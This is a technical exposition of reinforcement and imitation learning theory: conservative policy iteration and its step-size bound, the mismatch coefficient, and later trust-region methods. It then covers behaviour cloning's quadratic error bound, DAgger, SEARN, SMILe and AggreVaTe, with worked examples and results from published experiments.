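This is the average benefit of taking one action from π′ in a state that π visits and following π afterwards. Because both the states and the later actions come from π, this average doesn't give the true change in value. Conservative policy iteration corrects for this by limiting α.

The chooser must return a policy whose policy advantage is within ε of the largest that any policy could achieve. One way is to train a regressor to predict the advantages. If its largest error over the actions in each state, averaged over states, is at most ε/2, then the policy that chooses the action with the highest prediction meets the requirement. The bound is ε/2 rather than ε because the regressor may overestimate the chosen action's advantage and underestimate the best action's. A cost-sensitive classifier also works, and Lazaric and colleagues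 note that Kakade's thesis presents the algorithm in that form. Either way, only the average error has to be small, as in PSDP.

The guarantee for one update takes three steps to derive:

1. In any state, the mixture's average advantage is α times that of π′, because the average advantage of π over itself is zero.
2. With probability (1 − α)^t, the mixture has taken all of its first t actions from π. In those episodes, the state distribution after t actions is the same as under π, so the policy advantage measures the gain correctly.
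3. In the remaining episodes the state could be anywhere. Replacing its unknown advantage with the average under π introduces an error of at most 2R.

Adding up the steps with their discounts gives

J_μ(π_new) − J_μ(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × ( A − 2αR/(1 − γ) ).

The original theorem has a slightly smaller penalty, 2αγm/(1 − γ(1 − α)), where m is the largest absolute value of the average advantage of π′ in any state. The simpler form follows because m is at most R.

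The gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α². The best choice is α = (1 − γ)A/(4R), which guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R).

For R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, α = 0.1 × 0.1/4 = 0.0025. The first term of the bound is 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.0025, and the penalty halves this, so the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the rescaling, the gain is 0.0125 out of a maximum total discounted reward of 10. If α were twice as large, the bound would guarantee no gain. Sources that leave values unscaled, such as the lecture slides, use (1 − γ)² where Kakade and Langford use 1 − γ, but their advantages are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the step sizes are almost the same.

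A step of 0.0025 is one hundredth of the 0.25 that worked best for the robot. The formula is this cautious because it has to hold for the most harmful problem compatible with A, R and γ, and most problems are milder. But Kakade and Langford say that their original bound is exact for every α in a two-state example, so the caution can't be dismissed as loose mathematics.

In practice A is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it. It starts from μ and follows π, stopping after each step with probability 1 − γ, which produces a state drawn from d_{π,μ}. There it takes a random action and lets π finish. Multiplying the resulting value by the number of actions and by π′(a|s) − π(a|s) gives a nearly unbiased estimate of A. The algorithm averages enough of these to be within ε/3 of the truth and then applies a simple rule:

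- If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop and return π.
- Otherwise, subtract ε/3 from the estimate to be safe, compute α from the result, update the policy, and call the chooser again.

Whenever the algorithm updates, the reduced estimate is at least ε/3, so J_μ rises by at least (ε/3)²/(8R) = ε²/(72R). Since J_μ can't exceed R, there are at most 72R²/ε² updates. When the algorithm stops, the true policy advantage is below ε, and because the chooser is within ε of the best, no policy has a policy advantage of 2ε or more. These guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for a failure rate δ set in advance, and none of the quantities depends on the number of states.

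### The mismatch coefficient

A small policy advantage means that the final policy has little room for improvement in the states it visits from μ. What matters is its value from D compared with that of an optimal policy π*. Kakade and Langford bound this gap by

J_D(π*) − J_D(π) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) × max_s [ d_{π*,D}(s) / d_{π,μ}(s) ] ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)² × max_s [ d_{π*,D}(s) / μ(s) ].

The gap depends, by the performance difference lemma, on the learner's advantages in the states that π* visits, but the algorithm has made the best available advantages small only over the learner's own states. As with any starting distribution, the change of states can multiply the average by at most the mismatch coefficient C, the largest ratio between the two distributions. The second inequality replaces the learner's state distribution d_{π,μ}, which is not known in advance, with μ and introduces another factor of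 1/(1 − γ). It holds because the starting states alone contribute (1 − γ)μ to d_{π,μ}.

The guarantee is polynomial in every quantity, but it can still allow a very large number of calls to the chooser. If γ = 0.9, R = 1 and the mismatch between π* and μ is 10, a gap of at most 0.1 requires 2ε × 100 × 10 ≤ 0.1, so ε can be at most 0.00005. At that value, the limit of 72/ε² allows almost 29 billion calls. The result is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting running time.

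A poor restart distribution can trap the algorithm. Suppose the robot's current policy works fast in the workshop and still goes left in 1% of episodes, so its value is 0.495. Going left appears worthless under this policy because the robot earns nothing by working fast. The only available improvements are always going right, which gains 0.005, and working slowly in the workshop, which gains 1 but only in 1% of episodes. Together they gain 0.015 on average, which is below a stopping threshold of 0.05, so the algorithm stops at once, although the best policy earns 1. The best policy enters the workshop 100 times as often as the current one, so C is 100.

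If half the episodes begin in the workshop instead, the mismatch drops from 100 to about 2, and working slowly gains about 0.5 on average. The algorithm keeps updating until the robot mostly works slowly, which makes going left the better choice at the junction.

Learning can also make the mismatch worse. Kakade and Langford show this in a two-state example with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its reward fastest. As the policy improves in the first state, it visits the second less often, and the frequency of those visits drops from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷. The reward stays almost flat for a very long time because the useful improvements lie in the second state.

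A uniform μ, a natural remedy, works well only if the optimal policy spreads its visits widely. If that policy spends most of its time in one state out of a million, C under a uniform μ is close to a million. C can therefore depend on the number of states, which appears nowhere else in the analysis. Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of where a good policy goes to choose μ. Such knowledge is sometimes easy to get. Lazaric and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole, where good policies keep it near the upright position.

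The guarantee of steady improvement also applies only to J_μ. An update that raises the average value over start states drawn from μ can lower it over those drawn from D, and Kakade and Langford concede that in general one can't improve both at every step. They propose mixing some of D into μ but give no formal result for this.

It isn't clear that conservative steps are worthwhile. Lazaric and colleagues report a 2012 comparison by Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric in which conservative policy iteration needs more rounds, and so more samples, than the full-step method for the same accuracy, and may settle on policies that are no better. Its advantage is that the coefficient in its bound involves only the states that an optimal policy visits. The full-step analysis must also cover the states reached by following the optimal policy for a while and then switching to another. The conservative method is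 therefore more attractive when someone has a good idea of which states π* visits. It loses this advantage if the full-step method converges to one policy, because the two bounds then have the same coefficient.

### Later versions of the conservative step

The imitation learning algorithms SEARN and SMILe soon adopted the mixture update. In reinforcement learning, the idea behind it has been more influential than the mixture itself. The lecture slides separate the argument into two parts. First, a mixture changes the action probabilities in any state by at most 2α in total. Second, a change of that size moves the discounted state distribution by at most 2γα/(1 − γ), which is 0.045 for γ = 0.9 and α = 0.0025. Only the first part depends on the update being a mixture, so the second applies to any update that keeps the new policy close to the old one in every state.

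Trust-region methods limit how much the policy changes in each update. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between successive policies. Proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping the ratio between the new and old action probabilities. Safe policy iteration (2013) keeps conservative policy iteration's mixture of old and new policies but computes the mixing weight α from the measured difference between the two policies and the spread of the advantages, which permits longer steps when these are small.

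Memory is one practical obstacle to using the original algorithm, because its mixture contains every classifier trained so far. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2019), in *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration*, report that nobody had run it with neural networks before. They train one network to estimate action values and a second to imitate the mixture of the current policy and the greedy one, so they need to store only the latest networks. They also drop the restart distribution, learn from stored past experience, and replace full rollouts with one-step estimates. They acknowledge that the original guarantees depend on the components they dropped or replaced.

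They compared the result with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values with a neural network and acts greedily. On CartPole, a simple balancing task with a maximum score of 500, their method settled at about 480 with a standard deviation near 20 over 50 runs, while DQN settled at about 300 with a standard deviation near 200. A constant α of 0.001 made learning very stable but slow. An α that adapted to the estimated advantage made learning faster and kept most of the stability. These results match the theory's predictions, though the authors acknowledge that the DQN settings were poorly suited to the task.

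Their method beat DQN on 15 of 20 Atari games. These results are less informative about conservative steps, because the authors chose a fast rate to save computing time, learning was no longer clearly more stable, and the program collected its experience by acting greedily on the value network instead of following the mixture. They also left out the hardest exploration games, where a missing restart distribution would matter most.

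*Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2023) reduces the number of samples needed to reach an ε-functional local optimum, which is roughly a policy over which no other policy in the class has a policy advantage above ε. The original algorithm makes on the order of 1/ε² updates and needs about 1/ε² trajectories for each, or 1/ε⁴ in all. The variance-reduced version needs on the order of 1/ε³, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires 1,000 times as many samples instead of 10,000 times.

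The number of samples needed to reach a policy within ε of the global optimum falls from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε², the usual rate for estimating an average. This result assumes state coverage, which keeps the mismatch bounded, and policy completeness, which means roughly that the class always contains a nearly greedy improvement on the current policy. The learner therefore still needs a good restart distribution, even though it uses samples more efficiently. The results hold however the policy is parameterized, because the algorithm moves between policies directly instead of following a gradient in their parameters.

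Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, get a form of steady improvement while taking the full greedy step. They change how the algorithm estimates values. Each round chooses a new estimate f of the current policy's action values, as far as possible from the previous estimate, subject to two conditions on every state and action:

- f is at least as high as the previous estimate.
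- f is no higher than the expected reward plus γ times f at the next state, with the current policy choosing the next action.

Repeatedly applying the second condition to its own right-hand side replaces more and more of f with actual rewards, so f can never exceed the policy's true value. The greedy step picks the actions with the highest f, which can only raise the right-hand side, so f is also a lower bound on the new policy's value. The estimates also never fall.

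The policies may still get worse from one round to the next, but their values cannot fall below the current estimate. This guarantee is stronger the higher the estimate rises. Leaving f unchanged always satisfies both conditions, so with a poor class of functions the estimate may hardly rise and the lower bound may be weak. Accordingly, the paper's bound on the final gap grows with how much the last estimate violates the equation for optimal values.

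Eshwar and colleagues argue that conservative policy iteration and TRPO require accurate values for every state and action. This overstates what Kakade and Langford's algorithm needs, since its chooser only needs a small average error. Eshwar and colleagues' own method is more demanding, because both of its conditions must hold for every state and action, and checking the second requires knowing the transition probabilities. For larger problems, they replace the conditions with penalties on sampled transitions and leave a guarantee for that version to future work.

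In experiments, the penalties worked well on small tasks. Over 25 runs on CartPole, the estimate stayed below the measured return for 99% of training, compared with 47% for PPO and 23% for DQN. The method first solved the task after about 14,800 steps, about the same as PPO and half as many as DQN. The proposed next tests are Atari and the MuJoCo robot simulations.

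## Imitation as classification: behaviour cloning and DAgger

In imitation learning, an expert demonstrates good actions, so the learner doesn't have to find them by trial and error as conservative policy iteration does. The simplest way to use the demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which records the states the expert visits and the actions the expert takes there, then trains a classifier to predict the action from the state. It needs no reward function, and the learner never acts in the environment during training.

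The classic example of behaviour cloning is ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's self-driving vehicle of 1989. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how Pomerleau drove the car to collect coarse camera images with matching steering angles, and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. It then considers a simpler version, in which a linear predictor learns to steer a car in a video game. The predictor's errors on new recordings are close to its errors on the training recordings, so it has not overfitted, but the car soon drives off the road. This happens because a small steering error leads to unfamiliar images, on which the next error is likely to be worse.

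### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy π disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's states, averaged over the T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later states, they would cost at most Tε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that compounding errors make the guarantee quadratic in the horizon:

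J(π*) − J(π) ≤ T²ε.

For a deterministic π, this follows from a short count:

1. Let the expert run an episode, and call the episode clean if π would have chosen every action that the expert took. If e_t is the probability of a disagreement at step t, then an episode fails to be clean with probability at most e_1 + … + e_T = Tε.
2. The expert earns at most T in any episode, so the episodes that are not clean contribute at most T × Tε to J(π*).
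3. Every clean episode is at least as likely under π as under the expert, because π always takes the actions in it. The clean episodes therefore contribute at least as much to J(π) as to J(π*), and the gap can't exceed T²ε.

We can refine the count by considering when the first disagreement occurs. A first disagreement at step t can affect at most T − t + 1 rewards, so if the error rate is ε at every step, the bound drops to εT(T + 1)/2. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) count only the steps after the mistake and get εT(T − 1)/2 in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, their notes on one of Bagnell's lectures.

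The gap reaches the full T²ε when all the mistakes come at the start. For example, suppose a road forks at the first of 100 steps. One branch gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads into a ditch, where the reward is always 0. The classifier takes the wrong branch in 10% of episodes and makes no other mistakes. Since the fork accounts for one state in a hundred, ε is only 0.001, but the learner loses all 100 units of reward in a tenth of its episodes. The gap is therefore 10, which equals 100² × 0.001. The same arithmetic applies to Ross and Bagnell's own example. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the cost of the cloned policy in that example. Restated in rewards, the policy keeps a share 1 − εT of the expert's value.

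Errors can also compound when no single mistake is disastrous. Matti Kääriäinen showed this in 2006 with sequences of binary labels. In the set-up, as described in Sokolov's (2018) lecture slides, each classifier receives the current input and the previous label. The previous label is always correct during training, but after training it is the previous classifier's prediction.

Suppose, for instance, that the labels record whether a lamp is on, and each input is a noisy signal of whether someone has just pressed the switch. The classifier misreads the signal with probability ε. After one misreading, all its labels are wrong until a second misreading happens to put them right. The probability p_t of a wrong label at step t therefore obeys

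p_t = ε + (1 − 2ε) p_{t−1}, with p_0 = 0,

and adding up the solution over all steps gives an expected number of wrong labels of

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) give exactly this formula for Kääriäinen's result in *Search-based Structured Prediction*. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, it gives about 29 wrong labels, although the same classifier makes only one error per hundred labels when given the correct previous label. For small ε, the number of wrong labels grows like εT²/2. For long sequences, it approaches T/2, which is no better than tossing a coin.

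The bound holds for a given classification error ε, however the learner achieved it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reconsiders the quadratic dependence for policies trained with logarithmic loss.

### Experts who act at random

Also in 2010, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, analysed cloning for experts who may choose their actions at random. Their learner watches the expert passively and trains a deterministic classifier for each step, with error at most ε. With rewards of up to 1 per step, they prove two bounds:

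- J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 2√ε T² for any expert.
- J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 4εT³ + Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the expert's value falls short of an optimal policy's.

The square root comes from dividing the states into two groups. In the first group, the expert chooses the learner's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁, for some threshold ε₁. At most a fraction ε/ε₁ of the expert's states fall outside this group. The first group contributes at most ε₁T² to the bound, and the remaining states contribute at most (ε/ε₁)T². The total is smallest at ε₁ = √ε, which gives 2√ε T².

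For the second bound, Syed and Schapire start from an optimal expert who chooses between two actions by tossing a coin. Both actions must be optimal, so a learner that always takes the same one does as well as the expert, even though it disagrees with the expert half the time. They conclude that near-optimal experts are easier to imitate. Halving the classification error halves the error term in the second bound, whereas halving the error term in the first bound requires reducing the classification error to a quarter.

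The quadratic bound T²ε also holds in Syed and Schapire's setting, so random experts do not explain why their bounds have √ε instead of ε. The count of clean episodes above requires a deterministic learner, which they also assume, but not a deterministic expert. One of their lemmas uses the same count, but only for policies that nearly agree with the expert in every state. For T = 100 and ε = 0.000001, their general bound allows a gap of 20, their bound for an optimal expert allows 4, and T²ε allows 0.01.

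This weakens the argument that a good expert needs to give fewer demonstrations, because that argument relies on comparing two upper bounds that are both looser than T²ε. The coin-tossing example is still correct, but none of the three bounds captures it, because at ε = 1/2 they all allow a gap larger than the total available reward.

### Forward training

The quadratic bound writes off an episode after the first disagreement because the recordings contain no information about what happens next. Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to let the learner act during training and ask the expert about the states it reaches. Their forward training algorithm learns a separate policy for each step:

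1. Train the first policy on the expert's actions at the start of an episode, as in ordinary cloning.
2. Run that policy for one step. Ask the expert what to do in the states it leads to, and train the second policy on the answers.
3. Continue to step T, always running the policies learned so far to reach the next set of states.

Like Langford and Zadrozny's 2005 reduction, forward training trains each policy on the states it will encounter in use. If an early policy makes a mistake, later ones learn to recover by copying the expert. Unlike that reduction, it uses only the expert's labels, so its guarantee also requires a limit on how much harm a mistake can do.

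This limit is the recoverability constant u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The performance difference lemma, in the form that follows the learner's states, expresses the value gap as a sum of exactly such costs. At each step the cost is zero if the learner agrees with the expert and at most u if it does not, so

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ uTε,

where ε is now the average error on the learner's own states. Take T = 1000 and ε = 0.001. The quadratic bound T²ε is 1000, which is all the reward there is, so it guarantees nothing. If u = 5, then uTε = 5, and the learner keeps at least 99.5% of the reward of an expert who earns the maximum.

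How much this helps depends on the task. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker in a flat field, where a wrong step does almost no harm, with one on a narrow ridge, where it may be fatal. However long the episode, u is small whenever the expert can recover within a few steps. In the lamp example u is 1, because an expert who can see the lamp gives the correct label at the next step. At the fork u equals T, because not even the expert can get out of the ditch, and the bound uTε becomes the quadratic bound T²ε. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that forward training has no advantage in such cases. Also, u can't be determined from the expert's labels, so someone must know from other evidence that mistakes are recoverable.

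Forward training is rarely practical. An episode of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 policies, and nobody can use the result until the last one is trained. Some tasks, such as continuous driving, also have no natural last step.

### Replacing the expert gradually

SEARN and SMILe learn one policy for all steps. Both start by following the expert and gradually replace it with learned classifiers, using the same kind of random mixture as conservative policy iteration. Unlike conservative policy iteration, which moves towards a better policy, they start with a good policy and move away from it, so the analysis has to show that each update makes the policy only slightly worse.

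Daumé, Langford and Marcu designed SEARN for structured prediction, where the output has many connected parts, such as the part of speech of every word in a sentence. The algorithm predicts the parts one after another. Its initial policy reads the correct output from the training data and always makes the best remaining choice. In each round, SEARN runs the current policy on the training data and estimates the cost of every available action in each state it visits. It then trains a cost-sensitive classifier h′ on these costs and mixes it into the current policy h with probability β:

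h_new = βh′ + (1 − β)h.

The proof considers how often an episode of T steps calls the new classifier. If it makes no such call, nothing changes. If it makes exactly one, the old policy acts before and after it, which are the conditions under which SEARN estimated the costs. The probability of two or more calls is at most β²T²/2, and the loss in that case is at most c_max, the average of the largest possible loss. One update therefore adds at most

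Tβℓ + β²T²c_max/2

to the expected loss, where ℓ is the classifier's own cost-sensitive loss.

The initial policy must eventually disappear, because it needs the correct output and that is available only in training. With β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, the probability that an episode still calls it is at most 1/T. Daumé and colleagues show that the final policy's loss then exceeds the initial policy's by at most

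2Tℓ_avg ln T + (1 + ln T)c_max/T,

where ℓ_avg is the average of ℓ over the rounds. The bound is nearly linear in T, but for a sentence of 20 words it calls for about 48,000 rounds, each of which changes one decision in 8,000. The authors describe these settings as pessimistic. The proof allows for a new classifier that always disagrees with the old policy, which is rare in practice, so they choose larger values of β by testing them on separate data.

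SMILe, from Ross and Bagnell, uses only the expert's actions. In round n it trains a policy to imitate the expert on the states that the current mixture visits. It adds this policy to the mixture with weight α(1 − α)^(n−1) and reduces the expert's weight to (1 − α)^n. At the end it removes the expert and scales up the remaining weights. The guarantee requires α to be of order 1/T² and the number of rounds to be of order T² log T.

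With larger steps, the mixture gives the most weight to the policies with the least relevant training data. After 20 rounds with α = 0.1, the expert still has a weight of 12%. Once the expert is removed, the policy from the first round, an ordinary clone, makes 11% of all decisions. The policy from the last round, which has the most relevant training data, makes 1.5%. If the mixture controls a car, the car is regularly steered by a policy with no training data from the edge of the road.

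### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, mixes the data instead of the policies. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011 with the following procedure:

```
D ← empty dataset
π_1 ← any policy in the class Π
for i = 1 to N:
    run episodes with the mixture β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π_i
    for every state s visited, add (s, π*(s)) to D
    π_{i+1} ← the policy in Π that fits all of D best
return the best of the learned policies on validation data
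```

In the simplest version, β_1 = 1 and every later β_i is zero. The expert drives in the first round, which makes that round ordinary behaviour cloning. From then on the learner drives, and the expert labels every state with the right action without carrying it out. If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the next dataset contains images of the edge with the expert's corrections. The older data stay in the training set so that the learner doesn't forget how to drive in the middle.

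Larger values of β_i let the expert take over some of the time in later rounds. This can save effort early on, when a poor policy would otherwise collect many examples of situations that a better one never reaches. The result is a single deterministic policy under any schedule.

### Why DAgger works

The proof treats imitation as no-regret online learning. In online learning, the learner chooses a policy each round before seeing that round's loss function. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, even though the loss functions change.

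Let ℓ(s, π) be 1 if π disagrees with the expert in state s and 0 otherwise, or any loss that is at least as large. For simplicity, assume that the learner, rather than the expert, chooses every action.

1. Define the loss function of round i as ℓ_i(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the states that π_i visits. This function can evaluate any policy, but always on the states of the current one. In particular, ℓ_i(π_i) is the loss of π_i on its own states.

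2. Let ε_N be the loss of the best single policy in hindsight, that is, the smallest value of (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π) over all π in the class. If the algorithm's average regret after N rounds is γ_N, then by definition

   (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

3. The smallest of N numbers is never larger than their average. At least one policy in the sequence, call it π̂, therefore has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.

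4. A low loss on the learner's own states is what forward training needed for its guarantee. The same use of the performance difference lemma gives

   J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ uT(ε_N + γ_N).

5. For strongly convex losses, γ_N shrinks in proportion to 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors. After a number of rounds of order uT, again up to logarithms, the term uTγ_N is no larger than a constant, so

   J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ uTε_N + O(1).

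Training on all the data collected so far is the online algorithm known as follow the leader, which picks the policy with the lowest total loss to date. The proof uses only its regret, so any other no-regret algorithm could replace it. If the expert chooses the action with probability β_i at each step of round i, the distribution of states in the data differs from the learner's own by at most 2Tβ_i in L1 distance. When β_i shrinks geometrically, the resulting penalty also becomes negligible after about T rounds.

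The theorem guarantees one good policy in the sequence, but not necessarily the last, so the procedure ends by comparing the policies on validation data. Choosing one of them at random and using it for a whole episode satisfies the same bound on average. Bagnell reports that taking the last policy is often good enough.

These steps assume that the learner observes the exact loss function in each round, which would take infinitely many episodes. With a few episodes per round, the general analysis by Ross and colleagues requires on the order of u²T² log(1/δ) rounds, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For u = 5 and T = 1000, this is tens of millions of rounds. They expect a finer analysis to replace T² with something close to T, and their experiments needed only 20 rounds.

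### What the guarantee assumes

Comparing 1000 for cloning with 5 for DAgger assumes that both methods achieve an error of 0.001. But ε measures errors on the expert's states, while ε_N is the best average error that one policy can achieve on all states visited during training. These states include near-crashes and other situations the expert would have avoided. They may be harder to classify, in which case ε_N is larger than ε.

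In the lamp example, ε_N becomes so large that DAgger can't help. Once the previous label is wrong, neither that label nor the switch signal shows whether the lamp is on, so no classifier with only these inputs can recover. The lowest achievable loss on the learner's own states is then as high as cloning's error rate. The bound remains valid with u = 1, but it doesn't guarantee a lower error rate than cloning's. DAgger could help if the classifier occasionally saw the lamp, because the aggregated data would teach it to rely on those observations.

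*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) calls this kind of shortfall "misspecification error", which arises when the policy class does not contain the expert's policy. Neither more computation nor a better algorithm can remove it. Much of the theory assumes a realizable problem, in which ε_N is zero and only the regret remains. Bagnell considers that assumption generally far too strict.

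He also describes a controller, trained with DAgger, that flew between the trees of a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. Many of its failures came from its small field of view and lack of memory. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More labels can't correct this if the right action depends on a tree that is no longer in view.

Follow the leader can fail badly when the loss is not convex, as with a plain count of classification errors. Suppose the class contains only two policies, one that drifts left and one that drifts right, and each reaches only states in which the other would be correct. Data from each policy then favour the other, so training can alternate between them for ever, and every policy it tries is wrong on all of its own states. In hindsight, either policy would have been wrong on only half of the combined data,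 so the average regret stays at one half.

A strongly convex loss, such as squared error with a penalty on large weights, prevents such jumps. After many rounds, one more dataset is a small fraction of the total, so with such a loss it can move the best-fitting policy only slightly. In 2022, Li and Zhang proved that the difficulty is general in classification, where no online learner confined to policies from the class can guarantee vanishing average regret in every such imitation problem. They therefore propose an "improper" algorithm, which may use policies from outside the class.

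Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more than SEARN does, since SEARN accepts any classifier. According to Bagnell, formal results exist only for learners with known no-regret algorithms, such as linear predictors and kernel machines. He adds that DAgger also works remarkably well with learners that lack this guarantee, probably because many are stable in practice.

DAgger also demands a lot of the expert. Cloning requires only a recording of normal work, but DAgger needs the right action in any state the learner reaches, including states a competent person would never reach. In driving, for example, a human must judge the correct steering angle while the car follows the learner's mistaken steering. The learner must also make these errors in the environment during training, which is harmless in a game but on a real road requires variants in which the learner requests help before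 a situation becomes unsafe.

### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues compared the methods on two video games and a handwriting task. These problems are small by current standards, but they show both how well the methods score and how they fail.

In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and a linear controller chose the steering angle five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because one good lap looks much like another and contains few recoveries. Bagnell reports that the cloned controller failed three or four times a lap. With SMILe at α = 0.1, the kart still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds, which the DAgger paper attributes partly to SMILe's random choice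 among policies. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

The expert for Super Mario Bros. was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could simulate the consequences of each action exactly. The learner received only image features and a short history, and used four linear classifiers to decide which buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 examples. Performance was the average distance Mario travelled per stage, where a full stage measured roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

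The cloned policy often got Mario stuck directly in front of an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get away. Under DAgger, the learner got stuck, received the expert's labels for that position, and learned to jump. DAgger averaged a distance of 2,980 when the expert had control only in the first round, and 3,030 when the probability of expert control halved each round. Ross et al. suggest that the expert's occasional help freed Mario and so produced more varied data, though the difference is small. DAgger also did better than SMILe and every SEARN setting tested. The best policy still covered only about 70% of an average stage, on levels that Ross et al. call fairly easy for a human player. The expert planner had information that the learner lacked, so the learner probably could not have copied it perfectly with any amount of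 data.

The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words, one letter at a time. The results were as follows:

| Method | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter classified separately | 82% |
| Previous letter as an extra input, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger | 85.5% |

The second row is equivalent to behaviour cloning. The extra input improved accuracy even though the classifier had to use its own guesses at test time. The image of a letter, unlike the switch signal in Kääriäinen's example, is usually enough to identify the letter whatever came before, so one error seldom causes a long run of others. DAgger's gain is therefore modest. SEARN did about as well when it replaced the whole policy in every round, although doing so had made it unstable in the Mario game. The authors attribute this to the policy influencing only a small part of the input, the one previous letter.

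### Corrections from people who keep hold of the controls

Robotics researchers still use DAgger, but they often change how it collects data. Frequently switching control between the learner and a human can make the robot oscillate, and people find it hard to give good corrections when this happens. In many current systems, the human instead decides when to take over, steers without interruption, and hands back control when ready. This produces better demonstrations, but during a long correction the robot visits the expert's states rather than the learner's, so the distribution mismatch that DAgger was meant to remove partly returns.

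Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, address this for a robot arm that must reach a lever in a narrow, cluttered engine room. They keep the uninterrupted corrections and generate the learner's likely mistakes by computer. Their policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so it can propose many different actions for the same image. They measure how widely these proposals spread along a recorded correction. They also simulate how far the policy strays from the recorded path, pulling it partly back towards the expert's actions so that it doesn't take another route. They use both measurements to calculate how much noise to add around the recording. They then add states at about that distance from the expert's path to the training set, with actions that lead back to the path.

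An earlier method, DART, also used noise to bring the expert's states closer to the learner's, but the expert had to work while the noise disturbed the robot, and someone had to tune the noise level by collecting data repeatedly. Wang and Kantor report that their method outperforms data aggregation without noise and performs as well as the best noise level found by searching over several, without needing the search.

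They tested it in a photorealistic simulator and in a simpler two-dimensional task. A planning program with privileged information replaced the human expert, so the results don't show how well people would cope with the method. DAgger's proof does not apply directly, because it requires each round's loss to be measured on states that the learner actually visits, and this method uses an estimate of those states. If the learner makes a kind of mistake that the estimated noise doesn't cover, the training data will contain no correction for it.

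## Labels that carry costs, and experts built by search

DAgger usually counts every disagreement with the expert as one mistake, whether it shifts a car slightly within its lane or sends it over a cliff. Suppose a drive lasts 100 steps and pays 1 for each step on the road, so that a good expert earns 100. Compare two learned policies:

- The first steers a little differently from the expert in 10 of the 100 states but never leaves its lane. Its error rate is 10% and its value is 100.
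- The second drives over the edge at the first step and earns nothing. From then on the expert would simply hold the wheel straight, and so does the policy. Its error rate is 1% and its value is 0.

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, warn that a method like DAgger may learn the second policy, because driving off the cliff makes the expert easy to imitate. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, since u is 100 here and the bound uTε allows a loss of 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100.

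We can weight each disagreement by the reward it would lose if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The first policy's mistakes then have weight 0, and the second policy's one mistake has weight 100, so the average weights per step are 0 and 1. By the performance difference lemma, multiplying these averages by T gives the exact value gaps, 0 and 100.

### AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell's algorithm, AggreVaTe (short for Aggregate Values to Imitate), collects these weights by experiment:

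1. Run the current policy from the start of an episode up to a randomly chosen step t. In the first round, let the expert do this part.
2. Try some action in the state reached, for example one picked at random.
3. Hand control to the expert until step T, and record the total reward from the tried action onwards.
4. After m such runs, add the results to those of all earlier rounds and train a cost-sensitive classifier on the whole collection. This is the next policy.
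5. After N rounds, return the policy that does best on validation data.

Each run evaluates only one action, so the classifier does not receive the full list of costs for any state. One solution is to train a regressor that predicts the recorded reward from the state, the step and the action. The policy then picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

The proof is DAgger's with a different loss. In terms of rewards, the guarantee is

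J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ T(ε_cost + γ_N),

plus a term of order Q_max T (log T)/(αN) for the rounds in which the expert did some of the driving. Q_max is the largest possible future reward, and α sets how quickly the expert's share of the driving shrinks from round to round. As before, γ_N is the average regret of the online learner. To define ε_cost, take any policy in the class and ask how much reward its choices give up per decision, compared with the best available action, if the expert always finishes the episode. Average this over all the states visited in training; ε_cost is the smallest average that any one policy achieves.

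DAgger's bound, uT(ε_N + γ_N), assigns every mistake the maximum cost u. If the expert always takes the best available action, no mistake costs more than u, so ε_cost is at most uε_N on the same states, and much smaller if most mistakes are harmless. With Syed and Schapire's coin-tossing expert, DAgger's error stays at one half, but ε_cost can be zero because neither choice adds any cost. Ross and Bagnell therefore describe AggreVaTe as a regret reduction and DAgger as an error reduction.

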